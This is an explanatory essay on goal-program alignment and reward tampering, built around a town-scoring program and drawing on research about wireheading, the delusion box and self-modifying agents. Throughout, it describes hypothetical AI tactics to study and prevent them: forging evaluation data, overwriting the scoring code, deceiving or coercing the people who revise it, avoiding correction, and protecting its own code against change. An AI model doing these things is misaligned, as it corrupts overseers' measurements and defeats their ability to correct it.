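# AI with the goal of running a program: how it could tamper with the program, and how the program could be insulated

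## What does it mean to give an AI the goal of running a program?

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. Some alignment proposals define the AI's goal using a computer program, called the goal-program. The AI's task may be to run the program, to make its result as high as possible, or to adopt the values that the program works out. These proposals use a program because it has a definite text and, for given data, a definite result, whereas an instruction like "make people happy" leaves a lot open to interpretation. But an AI could technically satisfy such a goal by interfering with the program, or with something the program depends on, without achieving anything its designers wanted.

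### Goals, programs and a town

An AI is goal-directed if it chooses its actions for what they are likely to bring about. Theorists make this precise with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent rarely knows exactly what an action will lead to, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the largest sum. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) writes it as V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s), where B(s | a) is the agent's own probability that action a leads to state s, and u(s) is the utility of that state. The paper's running example is a chess player with utility 1 for a won board and −1 for a lost one. A move with a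 70 per cent chance of winning and a 30 per cent chance of losing has an expected utility of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Saying that such an agent "wants" to win means only that it chooses moves by this calculation, and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

A program is a finite list of instructions. Its input is the data it receives, its output is the result it returns, and its execution is the physical process in which a computer carries out the instructions. The program is distinct from its execution, since it can sit on a disk for years without being run, and a thousand machines can execute it at once. If a program is deterministic, meaning that it involves no chance, the same input always gives the same output. That output is fixed before anyone runs the program, just as the millionth digit of pi is fixed before anyone calculates it. An AI can still affect whether a machine performs the computation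 and what number ends up on a screen or in memory.

Programs can express more of an ordinary goal than one might expect. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected scored single-player games that people had made up. They modelled the goal of each game as a program that produces a reward, including any rules about when things must happen. Games are an easy case because whoever invents one also decides what counts as winning, while nobody has that authority over a goal like "make this town a good place to live".

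Suppose somebody writes a program P that reads a data file D and prints a score from 0 to 100. D describes a real town's rents, air quality and hospital waiting times, and includes a survey of the residents. P's author intends a high score to mean that life in the town is good. P is deterministic, and on today's file it prints 62. An AI's goal could refer to P in three different ways.

### Running it, scoring high on it, adopting its values

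An AI fulfils an execution objective to the extent that the goal-program runs. If the goal-program is P, the AI succeeds once a computer has carried out P's instructions on the file D. A score of 3 is as good as a score of 97 under this objective, and the outcome would be no worse if the town burned down. This is a silly goal for P, because the run takes a moment and nothing of value happens in it. Execution objectives suit programs that are worth running for their own sake, such as a simulated world with people living in it. The designers can also choose whether one complete run is enough or whether every further run, or every further step of a program that never halts, counts as a gain.

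An AI with an output objective does better the higher the value the program returns, so it does better if P returns 97 than if P returns 62. The town matters to this AI only because it affects the file, which affects the score. Everitt and Hutter's chess player tries to reach winning positions if its utility function refers to the board. If it instead aims to maximise a reward signal, it uses the board only to predict that signal. Everitt and Hutter compare this difference to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user the most pleasant delusions but leaves them useless to the real world. The reward maximiser would enter the machine, and the agent that cares about the board would not. An AI with an output objective for P falls between these two agents. P's returning 97 is a real event, as a checkmate is, but the people who wrote P cared about that event only as evidence about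 the town.

Under indirect normativity, the program supplies the AI's values. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Indirect normativity* describes the approach as specifying values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, rather than writing them down directly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the approach, and Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave the first precise version he knew of that did not obviously lead to terrible consequences. In *Indirect decision theory*, on the site Arbital, Christiano defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. Nobody knows what that reflection would conclude, but he expects an AI to behave sensibly in the meantime, in light of its uncertainty.

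P's score for a single file is not a set of values, because it doesn't rate the alternatives. But P can score any file, so we can define the utility of each condition the town might be in as P's score for a file that accurately describes that condition. An AI with those utilities would try to change the town's rents and waiting times, and it would succeed if an accurate file about the real town would score high. It might never run P, if it could work out what P would print some other way.

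People confuse the three goals because the same sequence of events usually advances all of them: the town improves, a clerk updates the file, somebody runs P, and the score goes up. When one of those steps is missing, one goal can advance without the others. If a new clinic opens and waiting times fall, but nobody updates the file or runs P again, only the AI with indirect normativity gains. If somebody instead reruns P on the old file and it prints 62 again, only the AI with an execution objective gains, provided that its objective counts repeated runs.

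Running the program is also the end itself under an execution objective, whereas under indirect normativity it is at most a means of finding out what to value. This difference could matter a great deal if the program contained simulated people who suffered during the run. An AI that needed only the conclusion could look for a way to reach it with less suffering, while an AI with an execution objective would still have to run the program.

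### Leake's insulated goal-program

In 2022 Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at the alignment research organisation Orthogonal, proposed the insulated goal-program scheme, which divides alignment into two jobs. The first is to build a very intelligent AI whose only ultimate goal is to run a given program, called the goal-program. The second is to design a goal-program that produces something of value when it runs. Insulation means any arrangement that keeps the AI's actions from affecting what the goal-program computes.

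The division is supposed to make the second job much easier. Anyone who writes a scoring rule for a superintelligent AI to maximise has to expect the AI to search for every weakness in the rule. Someone writing an insulated goal-program would not face this problem, because the powerful AI outside would aim only to keep the program running, whatever happened inside it. The program could therefore rely on imperfect parts, or on simulated researchers who take as long as they need to work out what should happen next.

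The AI has reason to leave the program alone because its goal is to run that specific program. An edited copy is a different program, so running it brings the AI no closer to its goal. Long runs of variants would also use up computing power that the AI could spend on the original. Leake hedges, writing that there is "supposedly" no reason for the AI to bother with variants. The argument also depends heavily on the AI having an execution objective. An AI that cares only whether the program runs has no preference among the program's possible results, whereas an AI with an output objective does.

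Making the program deterministic closes off a second way for the AI to tamper with it. If a program draws on live data or random events, its result depends on the world, which the AI can change. If it takes nothing in while it runs, its code determines everything it will ever compute. But a program sealed in this way may contain no information about the people it is meant to serve, so Leake would ideally give it one input, the state of the world before the AI changed anything. A later description would describe what the AI had made, because she expects the AI to turn everything it can reach into computing hardware for the program. She accepts this on condition that people, or at least their values, survive inside the program.

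The equivalent for P is to copy the town's file the day before switching on the AI and write the copy into P itself. P then has no open input, so it prints 62 on every faithful run, whatever later happens to the town. An AI with an execution objective has no reason to object to this.

The scheme belongs to a wider approach that Leake calls formal alignment. Like the scheme, this approach has two parts, which alignment researchers usually call outer and inner alignment. The first is to find a goal, stated entirely in mathematics, that leads to good outcomes when pursued. The second is to build an AI that pursues it. Running a goal-program is one candidate for the goal. Another is QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), which became Orthogonal's main candidate and defines the goal by the answer a person would have given to a different question.

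*Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (Leake, 2023) argues for stating the goal in mathematics. A goal phrased in human concepts depends on how the AI understands those concepts, and that understanding may change as the AI learns and modifies itself. For a mathematical goal, it is a factual question whether a reasoner with unlimited computing power would act well if given that goal. If it would, a real AI with the same goal should come closer to acting well as it becomes more capable, whereas other goals might fail once the AI became strong enough. Leake also held that the AI of 2023 was not a strong agent with a coherent goal, so designers would have to build something new, with the goal chosen from the start, rather than correct existing systems.

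Several readers of that post were unpersuaded. One replied that moral judgement relies on fuzzy recognition of features, which no simple formula can capture. This seems right as an objection to writing morality down in equations, but it has less force against a goal-program, which can contain the people who do the judging, or a simulation of them. Only the statement of what to run has to be exact. Another reader doubted that a strong agent pursuing one coherent goal is a viable form for a capable system, and that doubt applies to every goal of this kind.

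### Wireheading, tampering and gaming

The word "wireheading" goes back to an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. Rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards such as food. In AI, wireheading means securing the signal of success directly instead of doing what the signal was supposed to measure. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives the example of a system rewarded for good summaries, which can learn to write better ones or gain control of the measurement and report better scores. Everitt and Hutter's reward-seeking chess player, once it is clever enough, similarly modifies its sensors so that they always report a win.

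*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that tells a learning agent how well it is doing. A reward function, typically a program on a nearby computer, turns information about the world into the number that the agent maximises. Sensors supply that information, and the user can often update the program. An agent tampers when it interferes with any part of this system to weaken or break the link between the number and the intended task. For an AI with the goal of running a program, tampering means changing the program, its inputs, its result or the way it is updated so that the score is no longer linked to the intended task.

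An AI can also get an undeserved score without tampering with any of the machinery. Suppose P awards points for every clinic in town but, through an oversight, doesn't check whether the clinics have doctors. An AI with an output objective puts up a row of empty buildings, the clerk records them truthfully, and P, working exactly as written, prints 80. This is gaming, the exploitation of a badly written goal, and the solution is to write P better. If the number of clinics in the file goes up when nobody has built anything, rewriting P doesn't help, because P was not at fault. Africa and Ting likewise recommend a better specification for exploits of a badly specified reward, but for wireheading they recommend systems that do not control their own reward signal and cannot come to control it.

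The line between exploiting a loophole and tampering is less clear than these examples suggest. Africa and Ting mention a robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object, and they classify this as exploiting a loophole. Everitt and colleagues say one would intuitively call holding a picture in front of the camera input tampering, and they describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which false information fools a working reward function.

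They decide what counts as tampering by asking what the designers assumed. In their example, an agent in a small grid world pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two squares of the grid set how much reward each kind of object earns, and visiting a third square, which represents the user, corrects those settings so that only diamonds earn reward. The best strategy for a standard reward-maximising agent is to set both values to +1 and collect everything. This counts as tampering only because the designers treat the two squares as the reward function and assume that the agent will stay off them and will not avoid the user.

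The people who wrote P assume that its text stays as they wrote it, that D accurately describes the town on its stated date, and that the number people read is the one P computed. An AI that enters a false rent figure in D violates the second assumption, while a clerk who corrects a wrong figure violates none of them, even though the two edits may look alike on the disk.

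## Where could the AI interfere with the program or its result?

A clerk has to collect the figures in D, a disk has to hold P, and a computer has to run P and print the answer. Standard models of decision-making leave out the fact that all of this happens in the same world the AI acts in. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and nothing in the game can reach his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed channels for input and output, is smaller than her world, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Agents in Emmy's position are called embedded.

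The best-known mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so AIXI never appears in any of the worlds it considers. Theoretical results about AIXI therefore stop applying if its world contains a second AIXI, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Emmy's situation and models the environment as a computation that also runs the agent. The people writing P need only a small part of this theory, which is that the AI's hardware, the disk with P on it and the clerk's keyboard are physical objects in one world, and an AI that can act on the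 town may be able to act on them too.

### One evaluation, from the town to the ledger

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) suggests looking for weak points by drawing a diagram of everything the agent could affect. The next step is to ask whether the agent could modify each part, whether the part could receive misleading information, and whether its author could have specified it wrongly.

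The diagram for P is short. Monitors on rooftops measure the air, and a clerk combines their readings with the rents, waiting times and survey answers to make D. A computer loads P, runs it on D and prints 62. Another clerk copies the 62 into a ledger, and the AI is judged by that entry. P's authors meet once a year and may revise P. If the AI has an output objective and can affect every part of this process, whether it would gain by interfering depends on the exact form of that objective.

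The AI could start with the real town and pay everyone with a chronic illness to move away. Waiting times fall, D records the fall accurately, and P prints 70. This is gaming rather than tampering, because every step from the town to P's output works as P's designers assumed it would.

The boundary between the town and the sensors is harder to draw. Suppose the AI leaves the town's air dirty and installs a purifier beside each rooftop monitor. The monitors still work, and the air around them really is clean. Stuart Armstrong discusses similar cases with barometers, in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020). He thinks an AI that builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air is clearly wireheading, but he is much less sure about one that raises the pressure by filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide. His definition in *Defining AI wireheading* requires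 the measuring system to be much smaller than the property it measures. Installing the purifiers is tampering by that test, because they clean only a few cubic metres of air that are meant to represent the whole town's. I doubt anyone could say firmly whether it would also be tampering if the AI cleaned only the one district that happened to contain all the monitors.

The AI could tamper with the data file by submitting a thousand survey answers in the names of residents. Everitt and Hutter imagine a city, AItopia, whose governing AI learns what people want through a web form and discovers that it can fill in the form as often as it likes. The AI could also tamper more subtly, by persuading the clerk to record rents without service charges. Each figure in D would then be correct under the new definition, but P's authors assumed the old one. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes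 a similar case, in which an AI economist lowers reported unemployment by influencing how the surveys work, while just as many people remain out of work.

The AI would clearly be tampering if it edited the stored code so that P prints 100 for any file. Such an edit can also affect later runs. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines trained agents that rewrite the code around them, where an altered component passes to every later version.

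The AI could instead leave P's text alone and alter the machine, for example by replacing the software that performs additions. Comparing the stored text with an archived copy would not reveal the change. This is tampering with the result, whether or not the machine has still run P. The AI might not even need access to the machine, because a file that a program reads can sometimes alter the computation. Some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player execute arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, so even with just a controller, Alexei could do more than the game's designers intended. A survey answer that exploited a similar bug in P would be read as data but would change the computation.

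Even after P has computed the right answer from accurate data, the AI could tamper with the result. It could alter the printer's software to change the printed score from 62 to 97, or wait until the clerk has copied the 62 into the ledger and then overwrite the entry. Everitt and Hutter give a hypothetical case of the second kind. An automated system administrator notices that one variable in the computer's memory matches its reward perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then starts encrypting the whole system so that nobody can lower the variable again.

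Finally, the AI could interfere with the people who may revise P. It helps them if it shows them accurate evidence that P counts one clinic twice and they correct P, but it tampers if it shows them a forged study so that they drop waiting times from the score. It could also threaten them. Everitt and Hutter describe a household robot that takes its owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the owner gives less than full reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) calls such cases particularly worrying because an agent whose reward comes from a person has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

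### Tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs

Everitt and colleagues divide these cases by what the agent influences. Reward function tampering is inappropriate influence on the program that assigns the score, including its code, its output and the feedback people use to update it. Input tampering is inappropriate influence on the information that the program receives. The purifiers and the forged survey answers are therefore input tampering, while changes to P's code, to the machine, to the printed score or to the authors' judgement are function tampering. Forged answers are function tampering in AItopia, where the web form trains the component that assigns the reward, but here they corrupt only an input, because P reads its survey without being trained on it.

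Other writers categorize interference differently. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* puts changes to the reward signal in a separate category and uses "wireheading" only for them. Kumar and colleagues note that if an agent observes the same rewards either way, it makes no difference whether it rewrote the reward function or overwrote the function's output every time. The distinction still matters in practice to the people in charge of P, because they would have to look for the damage in different places.

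Whether an influence is inappropriate depends on what the designers assumed, as in the grid world with rocks and diamonds. For the function, Everitt and colleagues express these assumptions as intended conditions, which the users expect to hold, often without saying so. The users hope that under these conditions the program matches the rule they have in mind, or eventually will. An agent tampers with the function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail.

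The word "eventually" matters because an AI can tamper without changing P. Suppose P mistakenly awards points for high rents, and its authors plan to correct this at their next meeting. If an AI gets the meeting cancelled, it has tampered, because the authors were relying on being able to make the correction.

The agent interferes with the program's inputs if it changes the relation between what the program receives and the relevant facts by more than the designers intended to allow. Moving an air monitor to the other side of a roof for repairs changes that relation a little, presumably within the permitted range. The definition has to refer to the relevant facts rather than all facts, because a monitor beside a purifier still correctly reports the air at its inlet, so its relation to the facts as a whole hasn't changed.

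According to Everitt and colleagues, the two kinds of tampering differ mainly in how easily one can query what the agent has changed. The programmers who wrote P can run it on any file they like and see what it prints, but they can't put the town into a thousand different conditions to find out what D would contain in each.

Whether something counts as tampering depends on people's assumptions, so we can't identify it from the AI's behaviour alone. Armstrong accepts this and says that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder". If we care only about the score, as we might when two AIs compete at a game, an AI that seizes the scoreboard has done what we wanted.

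### Why a bare model cannot show tampering

The same dependence appears in the mathematics. The standard model in reinforcement learning, the training of agents through rewards, is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each state. We can describe the town this way by including everything in the state: the clinics, the monitors, D, the text of P, the ledger and the authors. The reward is the number in the ledger. If the AI overwrites P, the world moves into a state with a reward of 100. Building and staffing ten good clinics may also lead to a state with a high reward. Nothing in the model marks either plan as cheating, and the better plan is the one with more reward.

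Everitt and colleagues represent tampering by labeling part of the state as the evaluator. They write R(S; Θ) for the reward that a rule Θ assigns to a state S. At time t, the agent observes the reward R(S_t; Θ_t), where Θ_t is the rule at that time. The intended reward is R(S_t; Θ*), where Θ* is the rule that the designers meant. If P starts out as its designers meant it, and the AI overwrites it without changing the town, the observed reward rises from 62 to 100 while the intended reward stays at 62. The model also needs a list of which combinations of state and action satisfy the intended conditions. None of this follows from the physics of the town, so P's designers have to supply it.

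Kumar and colleagues call the gap a "secure feedback assumption". In the standard model, the reward the agent receives always equals the true reward. They drop the assumption by adding a corruption function c. When somebody sends feedback d, the agent receives c(s, d), which depends on the state s of the world and, in the full version, on any question the agent asked.

Their simulation platform, REALab, has no protected reward channel. It can store the current score as the distance between two blocks in the agent's surroundings. The platform repositions one block at each update, so if the agent pushes that block, the error lasts until the next update. If it pushes the other block, which is the reference, every later reading is wrong. The researchers can measure the corruption exactly by comparing the number written with the number read. But they say they have no principled way to distinguish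 an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions its feedback depends on. If a monitor's battery runs down and the AI could have replaced it but didn't, measuring the error in D won't show whether the AI tampered. P's authors would have to say whether they had expected the AI to maintain the monitor.

### The delusion box

The AI learns of the ledger entry through its senses, so it could also interfere with the link between the ledger and those senses. In an example from Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a person presses a button when they see an apricot on a plate. The AI could make a fake apricot, seize the button, or change the connection between the button and what it perceives. Ring and Orseau (2011) built a general model of this last kind of interference in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*.

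Ring and Orseau split the agent's environment into an inner environment, which is the ordinary world, and a "delusion box", which applies a program to every observation before it reaches the agent. At first the program leaves observations unchanged. But each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary act in the inner environment and a new program for the box, so the agent can make itself observe anything. Ring and Orseau then consider what four idealised agents would do with the box. All four are variants of AIXI and differ only in what they maximise and how they weigh the future.

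The reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step, and it can prefer to do this without being certain that the box exists. Let p be its probability that there is a box, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p, counting no reward if there is no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r + (1 − p), assuming perfect rewards if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better whenever p is greater than 1/(2 − r). If the agent's reward were P's score divided by 100, r would be 0.62, and the agent would use the box by the time p passed about 0.72.

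The goal-seeking agent gains a utility of 1, once, when its observations satisfy a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that gain. It programs the box to produce the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal. If that series takes three steps and reaching the goal without the box takes ten, a probability of 2^(3 − 10), or 1 in 128, that the box works is enough to make it worth using.

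The prediction-seeking agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It cannot always predict observations from the real world, so it has the box produce an endless, predictable sequence of observations.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid a box that shows it the output of its own program. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and it would learn almost nothing from the box but can still learn a lot from the inner environment. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an optimal agent that already knows how its environment works, and they expect an agent that has to learn this to behave in much the same way. They call their results "statements" with "arguments" because not all of them are rigorously proved.

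The reinforcement-learning agent can use the box to falsify its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to use it to replace what they observe, so they lose touch with the world.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, simulated several such shortcuts. They placed a computable approximation of AIXI in grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 squares, with one tile that altered the agent's rewards or observations. In one version, the tile set the reward to about 10^16. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the tile, but those that planned far enough ahead used it consistently.

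The delusion box leaves P's chain untouched. P prints 62 and the clerk writes 62 in the ledger, while the AI sees 97. This satisfies an objective about what the AI observes, but not one about the number P returns. As a remedy, Bill Hibbard proposed defining an agent's utility on its model of the world instead of on its observations. This requires the agent to have an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent without one has more basic problems than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

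The remedy of scoring an agent on its beliefs also creates new places to interfere. Majha and colleagues point out that the agent might edit the belief stored in its memory, or the routine that updates its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter had already shown in 2016 that some utility functions defined on states of the world directly favour self-delusion.

Ring and Orseau then consider a case closer to Emmy's, in which the environment can read and rewrite the agent's own code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box already gets the highest possible reward at every step, and it can lose that only if something changes its code. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. A goal-seeking agent might hide, remove threats or negotiate to make itself safe before it uses the box. The knowledge-seeking agent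 also protects its code, but it keeps investigating the world because it would learn nothing by only surviving.

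## When does interfering pay, judged by the AI's own objective?

An AI that can reach P, D and the ledger won't necessarily tamper with them. Suppose it has a year before the next evaluation, and the town currently scores 62. If it spends the year on the clinics and the air, the town improves to 70, the clerk records this accurately, and P prints 70. If it spends the year getting into the clerk's files instead, the neglected town slips to 40, but P reads a forged D and prints 100. The AI could also overwrite P so that it prints 100 for any file. The town would again slip to 40, but D would record the decline accurately.

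The best plan depends on which number the AI maximises:

| Plan | Number printed | Today's P on the file as it stands | Today's P on the town's true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the town | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Overwrite P | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Forge D | 100 | 100 | 40 |

An AI that maximises the printed number gains 30 points by either overwriting P or forging D. An AI that judges outcomes by applying today's P to whatever the file then contains would lose 30 points by overwriting P and gain 30 by forging D. Only an AI that maximises what today's P would return on the town's true state does best by improving the town. An AI with an execution objective, which only has to get P run on a copy of today's file, gains nothing from any of the three plans.

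Guarding the file may not remove the incentive to forge it. Let q be the probability that someone discovers the forgery and restores an accurate file, so that P prints 40. The forged plan then has an expected printed score of 100(1 − q) + 40q = 100 − 60q, which is more than 70 whenever q is below one half. A more capable AI would presumably be harder to catch. Everitt and colleagues likewise do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they look for objectives under which tampering doesn't benefit the agent. For the AI that judges plans by the town's true state, forging D is worth 40 whether or not anyone notices.

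### Reading a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to find out which objectives have this property. A square stands for one of the agent's decisions, a diamond for a quantity the agent maximises, and a circle for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means one thing may directly affect another. Dotted arrows lead into the squares and show what the agent knows when it makes each decision. The arrows never form a loop.

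In the diagram for the AI that maximises the printed number, the square is the AI's work during the year, the diamond is the number, and the circles are the town, D and P. One path runs from the work through the town and then D to the number. A shorter path skips the town and goes directly from the work to D, and another runs from the work through P. The designers want the AI to use only the path through the town.

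An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. It can have such a goal for a circle only if the circle lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a diamond. Here, both D and P lie on such a path. If we redraw the diagram so that the diamond is the verdict of today's P on the true town, the AI's work still affects D and next year's P, but no arrow leads from either to the diamond. The AI can't influence today's P because it was already in place when the AI made its decision.

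The diagrams also show a more innocent kind of influence. Suppose the AI reads D in spring to decide where to send nurses. D now affects the town, but only through the AI's later decision. The only reason the AI could have to influence D is to make it more informative, for example by repairing a broken air monitor.

An arrow means only that one thing may affect another, so a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one. If an arrow is missing, the diagram may also rule out a goal wrongly. For example, if the town publishes D and businesses move in because the figures look good, there should be an arrow from D to the town. Even an AI whose objective depends on the town's true state might then have a reason to forge the file.

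### Scoring the future by the present function

The first claim that Everitt and colleagues make is that a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. If the agent decides at time k and the last evaluation is at time m, it maximises the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed from t = k + 1 to m.

As before, S_t is the state and Θ_t the reward function at time t. The agent can raise the sum by improving the states or by changing the functions, unless the functions already give every state the highest reward.

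Current-function optimisation changes one subscript. The agent now maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed from t = k + 1 to m,

so the function it has at the moment of decision scores every later state. Suppose there are three annual evaluations, and the town stays at 70 if the AI works honestly and at 40 if it overwrites P. By the first formula, honest work earns 210 and overwriting earns 300. By the second, honest work still earns 210, but overwriting earns only 120.

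This doesn't yet settle how the AI will treat other people's changes to P. If this year's P mistakenly rewards high rents and next year's P rewards low ones, the AI may push rents up this year and back down the next. Such an agent is time-inconsistent, because its later decisions serve a different objective from its earlier ones. A change-aware agent (Everitt and colleagues write "TI-considering") predicts that its later decisions will follow whatever function it has by then. A change-blind agent ("TI-ignoring") plans as if its present function would govern all its later decisions. Both use the second formula, but they predict different future states.

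The second claim is that a change-aware agent can have only one instrumental goal regarding its reward function, which is to preserve it. This year's decision can affect next year's P, which affects next year's decision, which affects the town and therefore the score under this year's P. Next year's P matters to the AI only because it will guide the AI's later decisions, and keeping P unchanged keeps those decisions aimed at a high score under this year's P.

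This claim depends on three assumptions about the reward function. It must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It must be uninformative, meaning that the agent can't learn from it how the world will develop. And it must be state-based, meaning that today's function scores a future state regardless of which function is in force by then.

According to the third claim, a change-blind agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if the function is private and state-based. In this agent's plans, next year's P doesn't affect any decision, so it can't affect the score. This holds even if the function is informative, because the agent assumes that its later decisions won't use later functions as evidence.

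Each assumption could fail in practice. The assumption that P is state-based would fail if one of P's lines awarded points for the last printed score, because today's P would then reward overwriting P. The assumption that P is uninformative would fail if a change-aware AI could alter P slightly and learn something useful about the town from the authors' reaction.

Privacy fails when somebody else can read the function and responds to it. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that changes its function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. A commenter on *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*, a post about a computer that reasons about the world it sits in, describes a more extreme case. One agent wants to fill the universe with a certain pattern, and a second agent will destroy it unless it adopts the goal of filling only the upper half. The first agent does better by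 its original goal if it adopts the new one.

### Three agents among rocks and diamonds

The grid of rocks and diamonds shows how differently these agents behave. The reward at each step is the diamond setting times the number of diamonds in the goal area, plus the rock setting times the number of rocks there. The settings start with the wrong signs, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Stepping on a setting's square flips that setting's sign. The user's square corrects both settings and lies on the direct route from the agent's starting point to the objects. For simplicity, suppose there is one rock and one diamond.

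The standard agent compares what it can earn per step under the settings that will be in force. It earns 1 if it either leaves the settings alone and brings in the rock, or visits the user and brings in the diamond. It earns 2 if it avoids the user, flips the diamond setting to +1 and brings in both objects, so it tampers.

The change-aware agent scores everything by the initial settings. If it flipped the diamond setting, it would then bring in both objects, for a score of 1 − 1 = 0. If it crossed the user's square, it would then bring in only the diamond, for a score of −1. If it does neither, it will bring in only the rock and score 1. So it takes the longer route around the user, avoids the settings and collects rocks. It resists the correction without being programmed to defend its reward function, because the correction would redirect its later actions towards something that scores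 badly under its present function.

The change-blind agent also starts out scoring rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1, but it assumes that it will fetch the rock whatever happens to the settings. By its calculation, a detour around the user would add a few steps and gain nothing, so it walks straight across the user's square. From the next step on, its current function rewards diamonds, and it fetches the diamond as the designers intended.

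But the change-blind agent never had a reason to seek the correction. If the shortest route had missed the user's square, the agent would have collected rocks, like the change-aware agent. A change-blind AI in the town wouldn't cancel the meeting at which P's authors plan to correct their mistake about rents, but it might book the only meeting room for something else. It also has no reason to protect P from a disk failure, as a change-aware AI would. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that the choice between the two depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its function from accidents or for the user to be able to change it.

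Designers might make this choice without noticing, because it can follow from the learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will come next. Everitt and colleagues suggest that it may be change-blind by nature. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may be change-aware.

### From Gödel machines to a theorem

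Everitt and colleagues think that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem, while designing Gödel machines. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function, once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility. If it used the new reward function to evaluate the rewrite, it would readily accept a function that always returned the maximum. Schmidhuber's solution was to have the machine score simulated futures with its current reward function.

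Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions share it. In 2011, Daniel Dewey argued that reinforcement learners would alter their environments to get reward whether or not they achieved what their designers wanted. He discussed agents that instead maximise a utility function of their whole history of actions and observations, and agents that learn their utility function as they go. Also in 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents that can replace their own code, and valued actions in a way that accounts for the replacement's later behaviour.

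*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned these ideas into theorems. In its model, each action has an ordinary part and a part that selects the agent's next utility function or its next policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. The paper compares three agents. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function and doesn't take into account that a modification will change its later actions. A "realistic" agent also uses its current function but predicts its later actions correctly. The ignorant agent corresponds to the change-blind agent, and the realistic agent to the change-aware one.

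The paper's example is a chess-playing agent that sends its moves as text and finds a bug that lets it submit a command setting its utility to 1 in every situation. For the hedonistic agent, this is the best possible move because it gives the highest total utility that any course of action could. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, that expected total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Afterwards, the agent only has to make sure that nobody changes its utility function back. At worst, it becomes what the paper calls a survival agent, which does nothing but keep itself going.

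The ignorant agent assigns the same value to a plan with or without the modification. It won't seek the modification but may make it by accident, much as a robot might damage its own circuits. The realistic agent predicts that a future self with a constant utility of 1 would have no reason to play well and would win less often, so it rejects the modification.

Hibbard had already proved that an agent of this kind has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. But his result also holds for ignorant agents, so it shows only that a good outcome is possible. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster, because that does no harm. This gives designers an alternative to punishing self-modification, which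 would require listing the acceptable modifications in advance.

The theorem covers only situations that the agent reaches, and it assumes the agent knows what each modification would do. Goal preservation also has drawbacks. If the initial utility function is wrong, the agent resists correction. If the designers meant the agent to change its utility function as it learned more, it would rather modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove a routine that makes it explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

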